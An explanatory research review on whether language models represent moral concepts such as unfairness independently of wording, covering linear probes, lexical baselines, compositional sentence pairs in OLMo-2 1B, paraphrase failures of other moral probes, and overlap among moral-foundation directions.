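# Do language models represent moral concepts independently of the words that express them?

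## What it means for a moral concept to be separate from its words

Large language models learn to predict the next piece of a text by training on large amounts of writing. People ask them whether an act is fair, harmful or done without consent, and the companies that build them train them to act on certain values. It is less clear what produces their answers. A model that calls an act unfair may have a representation of unfairness, a pattern in its internal numbers that appears when a text describes an unfair act, whatever words the text uses. Or it may be responding to words that tend to appear near moral judgments in its training text. The difference matters to developers because they train values using particular sentences in particular languages, and they want the result to hold for sentences, languages and situations that the training left out.

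Take one act of unfairness in four versions:

- It was unfair of the foreman to give Tom the whole bonus.
- Anna and Tom did equal work, and the foreman gave Tom the whole bonus for reasons that had nothing to do with the job.
- 工头把奖金全给了汤姆，这对安娜不公平。
- Anna and Tom finished the roof together in nine days. On Friday the foreman handed Tom an envelope with the $600 bonus for the job. Tom is married to the foreman's sister.

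The opening sentence names the wrong. The paraphrase has no moral word in it but spells out the comparison that makes the act unfair. The Chinese sentence means "The foreman gave the whole bonus to Tom, which is unfair to Anna", and its word for "unfair", 不公平, looks nothing like the English one. The envelope story never states the wrong, so the reader has to infer it from who worked, who got paid and who married whom. Tests of models seldom require this kind of inference. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise the field for relying on ready-made scenarios that already point out their morally relevant features.

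A model that answers "unfair" to all four behaves well, but its answers don't show how it reached them, because stories about nepotism with indignant comments are common in training text. Haas and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues also distinguish moral performance from moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains as the difference between producing acceptable outputs and producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Whether a concept is separate from its words is a narrower question than whether a model is morally competent, because a model could represent unfairness the same way under any wording and still weigh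 it badly against other considerations.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a model "has the concept of unfairness" may mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence.

The least demanding claim is that the model detects moral words, meaning that some internal signal changes when "unfair" or "betrayed" appears. If the signal also rises for "The word 'unfair' has six letters" but not for the paraphrase about equal work, it is evidence only of word detection. Failing to find any signal that separates sentences with such words from sentences without them would be evidence against the claim. Hardly anyone expects that result, because a program cannot predict text well without registering which words are in it.

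A stronger claim is that the model represents moral meaning across phrasings. This fits how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept, as a reusable unit of information that stays identifiable from one context to another. If the claim is right, a signal that researchers found on sentences containing "unfair" should also rise for the paraphrase and the envelope story. It should fall if a small edit removes the wrong, such as saying that Tom did the nine days' work alone. The claim becomes doubtful if the signal disappears when the wording changes, or if it rises for alarming words where nothing is wrong, as in a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process.

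A model might connect all the English versions of that meaning but have an unrelated representation for Chinese. To test whether the meaning is shared across languages, researchers can locate a signal using only English text and check whether it also works on Chinese text, preferably on a Chinese envelope story as well as on sentences with 不公平. If they have to locate the signal again in each language, and the results do not match, the model has two representations. Partial failure is harder to interpret. 公平 and "fair" do not mean exactly the same thing, so some of the mismatch may come from the concepts themselves.

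None of this establishes that the model uses the representation when it judges. A model can contain information that does not affect its answers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which a property could be extracted with high accuracy although the task did not require it. To test for use, researchers have to weaken the representation and check whether the model becomes less inclined to call the foreman's act unfair, while its answer about how long the roof took stays the same. An unchanged verdict is only weak evidence against use, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Evidence of use also does not show that the representation captures meaning, because the model may well rely on a word detector to reach its verdicts, and intervening on that detector would change them.

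Finally, the representation may not be specifically moral. It might reflect general disapproval, which people also feel toward rude remarks, risky shortcuts, ugly murals and badly supported conclusions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) illustrates the problem with an unfinished sentence that the model has to continue, "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The sentence has a moral topic, calls for a judgment of an action, and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer may be reacting to any of these features. A specifically moral signal would respond more to a moral wrong than to an equally bad breach of etiquette in a sentence of the same form, and an equal response would suggest general disapproval. The signal might also reflect emotional force. *How Language Models Organize and Structure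 Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) leaves open whether the part that several moral representations share is moral or only emotional.

### How researchers read and change a model's internal states

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, the hidden state. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, so a sentence of 12 tokens produces 192 such lists. Each layer adds something to what was there before:

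new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then transforms the numbers at each token separately. In the envelope story, the list for "sister" at first reflects little more than that word. It can also carry the fact that Tom, not Anna, got the money, but only after some layers of attention. A representation of the unfairness must form somewhere in these layers, since no single token expresses it.

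A direction is an arrow in the space of hidden states along which some property increases. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the direction for unfairness is (0.6, 0.8). A story with hidden state (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a story with hidden state (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2, so the first lies much further along the direction. The idea that models store concepts as directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

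Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. Two random directions among 2,048 numbers usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, is very unlikely to arise by chance. It may still not be meaningful, because hidden states resemble one another for many reasons. Directions that researchers built in the same way for non-moral concepts are therefore a fairer comparison than random ones.

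A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such a direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and classifies the text as "unfair" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights until the classifications match the labels as well as possible, and the trained weights give the direction. A probe for OLMo-2 1B has 2,049 adjustable numbers, and Reblitz-Richardson trained each one on 64 examples. With so few examples, a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on texts outside the training set is informative.

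The difference-in-means method needs no training. Researchers subtract the average hidden state of fair stories from that of unfair stories. If the unfair average is (3, 1) and the fair average is (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The method picks up everything that differs between the two sets, including differences of no interest. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) illustrates how much wording can contribute, using directions for the non-moral idea of being under evaluation. Two directions from the same wording and different test items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings of the idea had a cosine of only 0.37.

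Probes and averages only read. Steering changes the model as it runs, by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

changed hidden state = hidden state + strength × direction

With the numbers above and a strength of 1, steering moves the average fair story from (1, 1) to (3, 1), where the average unfair story lies. If the model now calls a fair division unfair, the direction influences its verdict. Researchers can also remove a direction. Setting the first number to 0 moves both averages to (0, 1), so they no longer differ along that direction. Both operations can disturb other things the model represents, so a changed answer is evidence of influence but doesn't explain the mechanism.

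Activation patching compares the model's runs on two versions of a story. In the original, the foreman gives Tom the whole bonus; in the other, he splits it equally. Researchers copy the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the equal-split run into the original run and measure how much the answer changes. Suppose the model's preference for "unfair" over "fair" as the next word is 2 in the original story and −1 in the equal-split version. If copying one head lowers the 2 to 1.4, that head accounts for 0.6 of the difference of 3, or a fifth. The measurement depends on the choice of texts. If they also differ in a moral word, the head may only be passing along that word.

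A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of vectors, called features, without being given a concept to look for. It approximates every hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features, perhaps 40 out of 16,000. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a name, which is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. A feature labeled "unfairness" may respond to injustice or to the letters u-n-f-a-i-r, and the texts in which it is most active may look alike in both cases. The method also misses anything that the weighted sum fails to reproduce, as Liga and colleagues note.

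### Why high accuracy means little without a lexical baseline

Hidden states contain information about the words in a text, so a probe can reach high accuracy on moral labels by detecting words that correlate with them. To measure how accurately words alone predict the labels, researchers train a second classifier that is given only which words occur in each text. Its accuracy is called the lexical baseline.

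*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that baseline classifiers which only counted words and short word sequences scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on collections of harmful and harmless prompts, close to probes on hidden states. A probe accuracy of 98 per cent on such data is therefore equally compatible with a representation of harm and with a list of suspicious words.

Better data lower the lexical baseline. Many studies use minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the feature under study, but how well this works depends on the feature. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares two kinds of pair. In the first, a single word gives the label away, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and the baseline is 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5. In the second, the verb stays the same and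 only a mild word changes, as when a man gives his last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, and the baseline falls to 0.63. A probe accuracy of 0.85 would therefore be unremarkable on the first kind of pair but a considerable result on the second.

A probe that beats the word-counting baseline may still be using only the meanings of single words. The baseline treats "betrayed" and "deceived" as unrelated, whereas a model's hidden states place words of similar meaning near each other, and a probe can score higher for that reason alone. Low-baseline pairs also help with this problem, because "hungry" and "wealthy" carry little moral meaning by themselves.

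To check the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 0.95 on real labels and 0.90 on random ones, most of its success comes from its capacity to memorise. This control does not catch lexical cues, because particular words line up with the real labels but not with the random ones. *Excess Separability* (2026), which deals with a different use of probes, therefore calls for both a test with random labels and the strongest classifier anyone can build from surface differences.

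### Which moral concepts, and which models

Research on moral concepts in models often takes its list of concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, a social psychology theory that Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 and later developed with Jesse Graham and others. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, whose opposites are harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation. Some versions add liberty, whose opposite is oppression. The theory groups care and fairness as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups together. Psychologists dispute how well this structure holds across cultures and populations. The dispute matters little for studies that use the foundations only to label example sentences, but it matters more for studies that expect a model's representations to fall into the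 same groups.

Moral foundations theory has no foundation for consent. A doctor might let students practise an examination on an unconscious patient without having asked. Even if the patient suffers no injury and never finds out, many people would object because nobody asked. Someone labelling this case by foundation would have to choose liberty, care or sanctity. An experiment built on the six foundations could therefore find a clear representation of each without showing whether the model represents consent. Liga and colleagues do include consent among their moral contrasts, along with harm, fairness, honesty, property and loyalty, but they mainly compare moral contrasts as a group with other kinds of judgment.

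The choice of model also matters. A base model has only gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, so any moral representation in it must come from that text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests and answer as an assistant, and developers often use this stage to shape what it endorses and refuses. Its moral representations could therefore come from either stage. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, as Liga and colleagues do for seven models.

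### Words and concepts in a system that learns from text

The distinction between word and concept may not apply to language models at all. A child can mind that a brother got the larger slice of cake before learning the word "unfair", but a base model trained on text alone learns about unfairness only from words and their order. It may therefore seem that its concept of unfairness could only be a summary of how certain words are used. This reliance on text also makes experiments harder, because writers use moral words when they describe moral situations. To separate the two, researchers have to write unusual sentences, which may be odd in other ways.

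How a representation was learned does not settle what it responds to, so a concept learned entirely through words need not depend on any particular word. Most people who know what simony is, the sale of church offices, learned about it from books and have never witnessed a case. They can still recognise one in a chronicle that describes a bishop taking money for an appointment but never uses the term.

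Learning to predict text could put a model in a similar position. Keeping track of who did the work and who got the money helps it continue the envelope story well, for instance when predicting Anna's next remark. The same kind of information helps with thousands of other stories, in English or Chinese, that share almost no vocabulary, and one internal variable for all of them may take up less of the model's capacity than a separate rule for each wording. Training isn't guaranteed to find this solution, and a large model has room for many separate rules. There is some evidence that it can happen, however. In a base model trained only on text, Reblitz-Richardson could read out morally loaded words early in training and, somewhat later, moral meaning that depends on context.

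## Reading moral meaning from a model when no single word gives it away

Reblitz-Richardson used two sets of sentence pairs to tell these two kinds of information apart. In the 240 standard pairs, 40 for each moral foundation, a single loaded word reveals the label. In the 200 pairs that the author calls compositional, only a mild word changes. In one compositional pair, a woman lies to her parents to "protect" her younger brother in one sentence and to "humiliate" him in the other. Both sentences describe a lie, so a classifier cannot use the word "lied" to determine which is worse.

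Earlier research had mostly relied on morally loaded words. Schramowski and colleagues (2022) reported a "moral direction" in the vectors that BERT, an early language model, produces for whole sentences. Short phrases naming actions lay along this direction in roughly the order that people rated them, from things to avoid to things to do. But the verb in such a phrase usually determines its rating, so the direction may have reflected only words for good and bad deeds.

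### How the compositional pairs work

The 200 pairs follow four constructions, with 50 pairs each. In the first three, the changed word alters the motive for an act, the person it is aimed at, or its consequence. In the fourth, role reversal, both sides of a pair are supposed to contain the same people and actions, with a different relation between them.

| Construction | Example (better / worse version) | Lexical baseline |
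|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| Role reversal | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

Every sentence has between 8 and 20 words, and the two versions share at least 60 per cent of their content words. Neither version may contain any of 47 strong words such as "murder" or "torture". Reblitz-Richardson needed about five rounds of rewriting to meet these conditions because they are hard to satisfy together. A contrast that depends on several words together is easiest to write by changing several words, but the overlap rule allows only one or two changes.

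The overall lexical baseline of 0.63 stays above 0.5 because the swapped word is still a cue. If "protect" occurs in several of the better sentences, a word-counting classifier can learn to favour other sentences that contain it. The scoring is also generous to the baseline, giving 0.60 to a classifier that is wrong 60 per cent of the time because its answers could be reversed. Both effects make the baseline harder for a probe to beat.

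Some of the labels are debatable. The dataset labels giving bread to the wealthy stranger as immoral, though most people would call it pointless at worst. It labels the judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner as moral, though many would call that a bribe. A probe trained on these pairs learns to separate the better version of an act from the worse one, a somewhat looser distinction than the one between right and wrong.

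### Training on three constructions and testing on the fourth

A probe could do well on the compositional pairs by memorising which mild words go with the better sentences. The four constructions share almost none of the words that carry the contrast, so Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three of them (150 pairs) and tested it on the fourth (50 pairs), repeating this until each had been the test set once.

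When the target pairs are the test, a word-counting classifier learns from the other constructions that "protect" and "safe" count in a sentence's favour and "humiliate" and "hurt" count against it. If "hungry" and "wealthy" never occurred in its training sentences, it has no weight for either word, so it gives both versions of the bread sentence the same score and does no better than chance. The classifier averaged 0.598 over the four tests.

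The probe on hidden states reached an accuracy of 0.848, with results between 0.80 and 0.91 for the individual constructions. When the training data included all four constructions, its accuracy on new pairs was 0.858, so accuracy was only 0.01 lower when the construction was unfamiliar. Each test has only 100 sentences, so a score of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, but even the lowest result is well above the word-counting classifier's. All these figures come from the finished version of OLMo-2 1B.

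The meanings of single words might still explain this result, even though a memorised list of words cannot. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all favourable words, so a probe that had found a direction separating pleasant from unpleasant words could apply it to a new construction without combining the words' meanings. The same problem affects Liga and colleagues' pairs, such as lying to save innocent lives and lying to save one's public face, because "innocent" sounds better than "face" regardless of the lie.

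The target pairs offer some evidence against this explanation. In the published examples, the pleasant word is in the morally worse sentence of each pair. Bread goes to a hungry or a wealthy stranger, and a coat goes to a shivering child or a bored heir. A probe that relied on a direction for pleasant words should favour the wealthy stranger and the heir, and so do worse than guessing on sentences like these, but no construction scored below 0.80. This argument assumes that the probe got no credit for consistently reversed answers. The author describes such credit only for the word-counting classifier. If the probe got it too, a direction for pleasantness could have scored well on the target pairs by being wrong about nearly all of them.

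A stronger test could compare the probe with a classifier that receives a vector for each word's meaning but no information about word order. Reblitz-Richardson compared the probe only with word counts. Outside morality, *Structured but Silent* (2026) used stronger baselines to test whether hidden states indicate which capabilities a request calls for. These include one built on short word sequences and one built on E5, a separate model that turns a whole sentence into a vector. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the property in question 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for these two baselines. A probe can therefore outperform baselines stronger than word counts, but nobody has shown this for the compositional moral pairs.

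### Why the role-reversal pairs matter most

If two sentences contain exactly the same words, no classifier that ignores word order can tell them apart, even with perfect knowledge of what each word means. Take this pair:

- Tom did the work, Anna watched, and the foreman paid Tom.
- Anna did the work, Tom watched, and the foreman paid Tom.

Each sentence has "Tom" twice and "Anna" once, and the remaining words are identical. Only the arrangement makes the second payment unfair. A probe that separated many such pairs would have to rely on information the model had computed by relating the people to the actions.

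Role reversal comes closest to this ideal of the four constructions, and Reblitz-Richardson treats it as the decisive case. It has the lowest lexical baseline, at 0.57. The probe reached 0.85 when trained on other role-reversal pairs and 0.81 when trained only on the other three constructions. The 0.85 result is 0.28 above the baseline, the largest gap of the four; the smallest is 0.20.

The published examples of role reversal fall short of the ideal because they swap a favourable word for an unfavourable one without exchanging anyone's role. In one, the prisoner is "innocent" or "guilty". In the other, a senator adds an amendment to "protect" whistleblowers from retaliation or to "expose" them to it. "Protect" also marks the better sentence in the motive pair about the younger brother, so even the contrast words are not completely separate across constructions. The role-reversal results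 are good evidence against memorised vocabulary, but they are weaker evidence than the construction's name suggests that the model works out who did what to whom.

### When the two kinds of information appear in training

Ai2 publishes snapshots of OLMo-2 1B from early in its pretraining, one for every thousand training steps up to step 36,000, when the model had processed about 76 billion tokens. Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes on each of the 37 snapshots, including the untrained model, and recorded when accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, first reached 0.70. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson also used two other sets of pairs. One set swaps a negative adjective for a positive one, as in "terrible food" and "excellent food". The other pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly scrambled version of it.

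| Sentence pairs | Lexical baseline | Step at which accuracy reaches 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral pairs | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical or scrambled | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

Reblitz-Richardson warns against using the timing to conclude that the model acquires moral words before moral meaning. The four sets reach the threshold in the order of their lexical baselines, so the compositional pairs may come later only because their sentences are harder to tell apart by their words alone. The step at which the threshold is reached also varies with how the pairs are divided into training and test sets. Across four divisions, it was step 4,000 twice and step 7,000 twice. On the standard pairs, separate probes for the six moral foundations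 all reached perfect scores by step 3,000, but each was tested on 16 sentences, too few to show that one foundation came before another.

The held-out-construction test gives a better estimate because knowing particular words helps little with it. Accuracy was 0.55 in the untrained model, rose to 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, and levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000. By this measure, the probe outperformed the word-counting classifier by step 2,000, only a thousand steps after the loaded words became readable. The later estimate of step 5,000 is partly a result of averaging over all layers, including those where the information is weak. The curve does establish that the information was absent at the start, formed within roughly the first 20 billion tokens, and remained for the rest of the period.

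In a later paper on the standard pairs, Reblitz-Richardson found that probes for all six foundations worked after the first layer, when attention has had only one chance to combine words. The compositional information was easiest to read in layers 8 to 10 once it had formed. A property that depends on relating several words should take several layers to build, so the difference in depth also supports the view that the two probes read different things.

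The compositional information is also less robust to noise. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states and recorded how much a trained probe could tolerate before its accuracy fell below 0.6. At first, later layers appeared much more robust than early ones, and robustness appeared to decline during training. Most of that was an artefact, because the numbers in hidden states are about eight times larger in late layers, so the same noise disturbs them less. When the noise was scaled to the size of the numbers, tolerance hardly changed after the first few thousand steps. At step 36,000, the probe tolerated noise about 15 times the numbers' typical size for the standard pairs and about 6 times for the compositional ones. Some of that gap is expected, because accuracy on the compositional pairs starts at 0.77, closer to the 0.6 threshold.

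The figure of 0.77 has two possible explanations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may only partly represent what these sentences mean. Or the probe may be the limiting factor, because it averages the hidden states over all the words, which discards information about word order. Accuracy levels off at the same value for grammatical and scrambled sentences, which fits either explanation. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the test on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. If accuracy rises on the moral pairs but not on the grammatical ones, the small model is the limiting factor.

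### What the experiment leaves untested

The compositional result comes from one small model. Reblitz-Richardson also studied OLMo-3 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, but only with the standard pairs. All the sentences are in English, as is most of the text both models were trained on, so the experiment doesn't test whether the representation is shared across languages.

The sentences are also short. Each states an act and, within a few words, the detail that makes it better or worse. The story of the foreman's envelope spreads the relevant facts over several sentences, so a probe that transfers from motives to consequences within single sentences may or may not work on it.

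Reblitz-Richardson describes three further checks that are customary for probes. The first trains the probe without any pair containing a given word, such as "betray", and tests it on those pairs. The second breaks the link between the label and superficial features such as sentence length. The third trains the probe on the original sentences and tests it on paraphrases. Reblitz-Richardson did not run these checks, arguing that the held-out-construction test already covers the first two and leaving the paraphrase test for future work. That argument is reasonable for individual words but less convincing for superficial features, because all four constructions come from the same dataset and follow the same rules on length and overlap. If the better sentences in all four constructions share a habit of phrasing, the probe could still use it on the held-out construction.

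There is also no evidence yet that the model uses the compositional information. An appendix reports that in the final snapshot of OLMo-3 7B, moral content was easiest to read at layer 10, in the lower-middle part of the network, while intervening had the greatest effect on the model's output at layer 0, at its entrance. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model stores moral information in one place and uses it in another, but calls the analysis exploratory and uncontrolled. A simpler possible explanation is that the appendix uses the standard pairs, which differ in a single loaded word, so changing the hidden states at the entrance comes close to changing that word.

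### Paraphrase tests of other moral probes

Other researchers have run the missing paraphrase test on their own probes, with discouraging results. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their data came from ETHICS, a widely used collection of labelled scenarios with separate parts for duty, consequences, virtue, justice and common-sense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 95 per cent accuracy on virtue and 84 per cent on consequences. Results were uneven when probes trained on one part were tested on another. Accuracy was 67 per cent from duty to virtue, but 51 per cent from common sense to justice, which is no better than guessing.

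Surface cues could explain this unevenness, because each part of the collection has its own sentence pattern and question, such as whether a scenario is just or whether some behaviour reflects a trait. Cues tied to those patterns would transfer unevenly. Xu and colleagues at first took the unevenness as a sign that the probes were not relying on surface cues, since a general cue should transfer equally well everywhere. After submitting the paper, they reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning and found a low correlation between the probes' predictions before and after. A probe that classified both versions correctly would have given matching answers, so they concluded that their probes partly depended on the collection's wording. They also steered models along the probe directions, which changed how often a model chose option A over option B but did not make its ethical answers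 more accurate.

Wang and colleagues found much the same for harmful requests. They kept the form of each request but gave it harmless content, so that instructions for making a bomb became instructions for making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been 99.5 per cent accurate on the originals classified only 20.6 per cent of the harmless versions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96 per cent when they reworded the harmless requests into other sentence forms, so the probe had learned how people phrase harmful requests in that dataset.

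These failures are compatible with the success on compositional pairs. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples most easily, and in both of these datasets the wording does that well. Its failure on reworded text therefore shows that the probe learned the wording, but not whether the model also represents the moral content along another direction. Pairs with a low lexical baseline give a probe less wording to rely on, so it is more likely to find such a direction if one exists. The results of Xu and colleagues make the missing paraphrase test more important, because their probes also looked convincing until someone reworded the sentences.

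*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested probes on new phrasings for a related question, with an intermediate result. The probes distinguished questions about whether an act is acceptable under a rule from questions about whether its outcomes make it acceptable, so they tested how the question was framed, not whether the act was wrong. On test questions that followed the training templates, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a word-counting classifier both scored 1.00. On 32 questions that Shi wrote from scratch, the classifier fell to 0.50 and the probe to 0.594. Shi interprets the difference as modest evidence that the probe captured more than word statistics. The probe answered 19 questions correctly and the classifier 16, and random guessing would get 19 or more right about one time in five. A hand-made list of keywords scored 0.75 on the same questions.

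Shi also tested the probe on whole sources held out of training, much as the compositional experiment held out constructions. The probe scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on three of them and 0.517 on the fourth, where both kinds of question began with the same words. It had probably been relying on differences in the opening words, since it failed only where there were none. The paper emphasises an average of 0.967, which leaves out the fourth source; including it lowers the average to 0.854. The direction also did not predict which style of reasoning the model adopted when the question favoured neither.

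Evidence from ordinary prose is more favourable. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions built from short invented scenarios also separate moral categories in natural text labelled by people. The two kinds of text differ in style, but they share moral vocabulary, so the directions may be responding to that vocabulary.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which of the model's neurons (its individual units) were most active on 54 moral prompts. They interpreted these neurons using descriptions written by another AI system. About 5 per cent of the descriptions concerned ethics, while many prominent ones concerned the setting, such as the lever in a dilemma about a runaway trolley. The researchers propose a "vocabulary trap", in which incidental words activate associated neurons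 and thereby change the model's verdict, even though the morally relevant facts are the same. They note that the small share of ethics-related neurons does not mean that ethics plays a small part, since a model could spread moral reasoning over neurons with other descriptions. The study involved no interventions, and testing for the trap would require rewording a dilemma without changing its substance and then intervening on the neurons that respond to the new words.

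## Whether fairness, harm and other moral concepts have distinct directions

A probe that separates the better version of an act from the worse one may have found a single, general signal for wrongdoing. For example, a foreman who gives the whole bonus to a relative is being unfair, while one who mocks a worker's stammer is being cruel. A model with only a general signal would represent both acts as wrong without distinguishing unfairness from cruelty.

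Reblitz-Richardson describes three ways a model could represent the six moral foundations. If their directions all point nearly the same way, with cosines close to 1, the model has a single moral signal for all six. If the cosines are close to 0, it has six unrelated signals. If the cosines fall in between, each direction is partly distinct and partly shared with the others. Reblitz-Richardson measured these angles, while a second group tested whether each direction works on new kinds of text and affects a model's answers. Both studies used only English.

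### From short vignettes to Reddit posts

Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues released *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* in January 2026 and later extended it to 14 models. They started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes that psychologists use, and had a language model write more until each of five foundations, excluding liberty, had a little over 200. In one care vignette, a girl points and smirks when a stranger drops a phone on the train. A sixth group of vignettes describes breaches of social convention in the same style. Thirty-nine people rated the original and generated scenes as about equally wrong, at 3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale.

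Each foundation's direction is a difference in means:

v = (1/|A|) Σ h(a) − (1/|B|) Σ h(b)

For the care direction, A is the set of care vignettes, B is the set of social-convention vignettes, and h is the hidden state at a text's last token. Yu and colleagues then scale v to length 1. Because the vignettes in B also show people behaving badly in public, the subtraction should remove much of what care vignettes share with any scene of that kind.

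The test used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. These posts are often long, argumentative and full of swearing, unlike sentences such as "You see a girl pointing". The researchers kept only posts with a single, confident label and scored each one along the direction. They then measured the standardised distance between the scores for one foundation's posts and those for a non-moral baseline. This distance is roughly how far one set of scores would have to shift to match the other, divided by the typical spread within a set.

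In the seven base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. The separation at the low end is very weak, since two bell curves 0.16 apart overlap by about 94 per cent. The paper also gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen moral post scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was above 0.55 in every case, but only slightly above it for the weakest directions. Even the best model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.66. The typical base model scored 0.61 for authority, the clearest foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the least clear.

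The choice of layer also inflates these numbers. For each case, Yu and colleagues report the layer with the largest separation among those where the moral posts scored higher than the baseline, as expected. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower in 33 per cent of layers, averaged over the foundations. Three of the four Llama models show such a reversal for fairness. With a random direction, the moral posts would also score higher in about half of the layers, and the best of those layers might show a small separation. The paper does not report results for random directions under the same selection rule, so it is hard to say how much of the smaller separations is due to selection.

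The appendix compares the length and sentiment of the vignettes across groups. Average length is similar. Sentiment scores, from a program that relies mainly on a list of positive and negative words, range from −0.19 for authority to +0.21 for loyalty, with the baseline, social conventions, at +0.01. Loyalty vignettes use more positive words than the baseline, so a single direction for negative wording cannot explain all five results. But loyalty vignettes describe betrayals, so their positive average also shows that the program misses much of an act's unpleasantness.

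No test controls for the moral vocabulary that the vignettes and the Reddit posts share. A word-counting classifier trained on the vignettes and tested on the posts would have provided a lexical baseline, and with separations this small, it might have done as well as the directions. The transfer to Reddit does show that the directions aren't tied to the format of the vignettes.

### How much the directions have in common

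Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation on 32 of the standard, single-word pairs and compared the resulting directions. In the middle and later layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between two foundations' directions was about 0.26. The average was similar in a 7-billion-parameter model (0.19 to 0.24, depending on the layer) and in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its components (0.22 to 0.29).

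A value this far below 1 shows that the six concepts are not all the same moral signal. Judging whether it is meaningfully above 0 requires values for other concepts, so Reblitz-Richardson built two comparison sets.

| Concepts | Sentences on the other side of each contrast | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | A matched neutral sentence for each moral one | 0.26 |
| Sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number, topic | A matched sentence for each one | 0.013 |
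| Six non-moral concepts | One pool of 40 neutral sentences for all six | 0.53 |

The second row shows that six probes built this way do not always overlap. The non-moral probes also classified their test sentences perfectly at their best layer, so their low cosine is not due to a failure to learn.

The third row shows an artefact that could have produced the moral result. Suppose two unrelated concepts have average hidden states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the neutral pool has the average (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the pool's average gives the directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5 because both directions lead away from the same neutral sentences. The measured 0.53 is close to this. The moral probes don't have this problem because each foundation has its own neutral sentences.

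Yu and colleagues compute all five of their directions by subtracting the same average for social conventions, so the directions share a component by construction. The shared component matters when the researchers use the directions for steering.

If the six moral directions consisted of one common part and six unrelated parts, a cosine of 0.26 would mean that the common part made up 26 per cent of each direction's squared length. The remaining 74 per cent may include what is distinctive about fairness or care, but some of it is noise, because each probe learned from few examples. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, the new directions had cosines of only about 0.8 to 0.85 with the originals in these layers. Some of the remainder may also reflect the topics and loaded words that happen to occur in the 32 pairs for each foundation.

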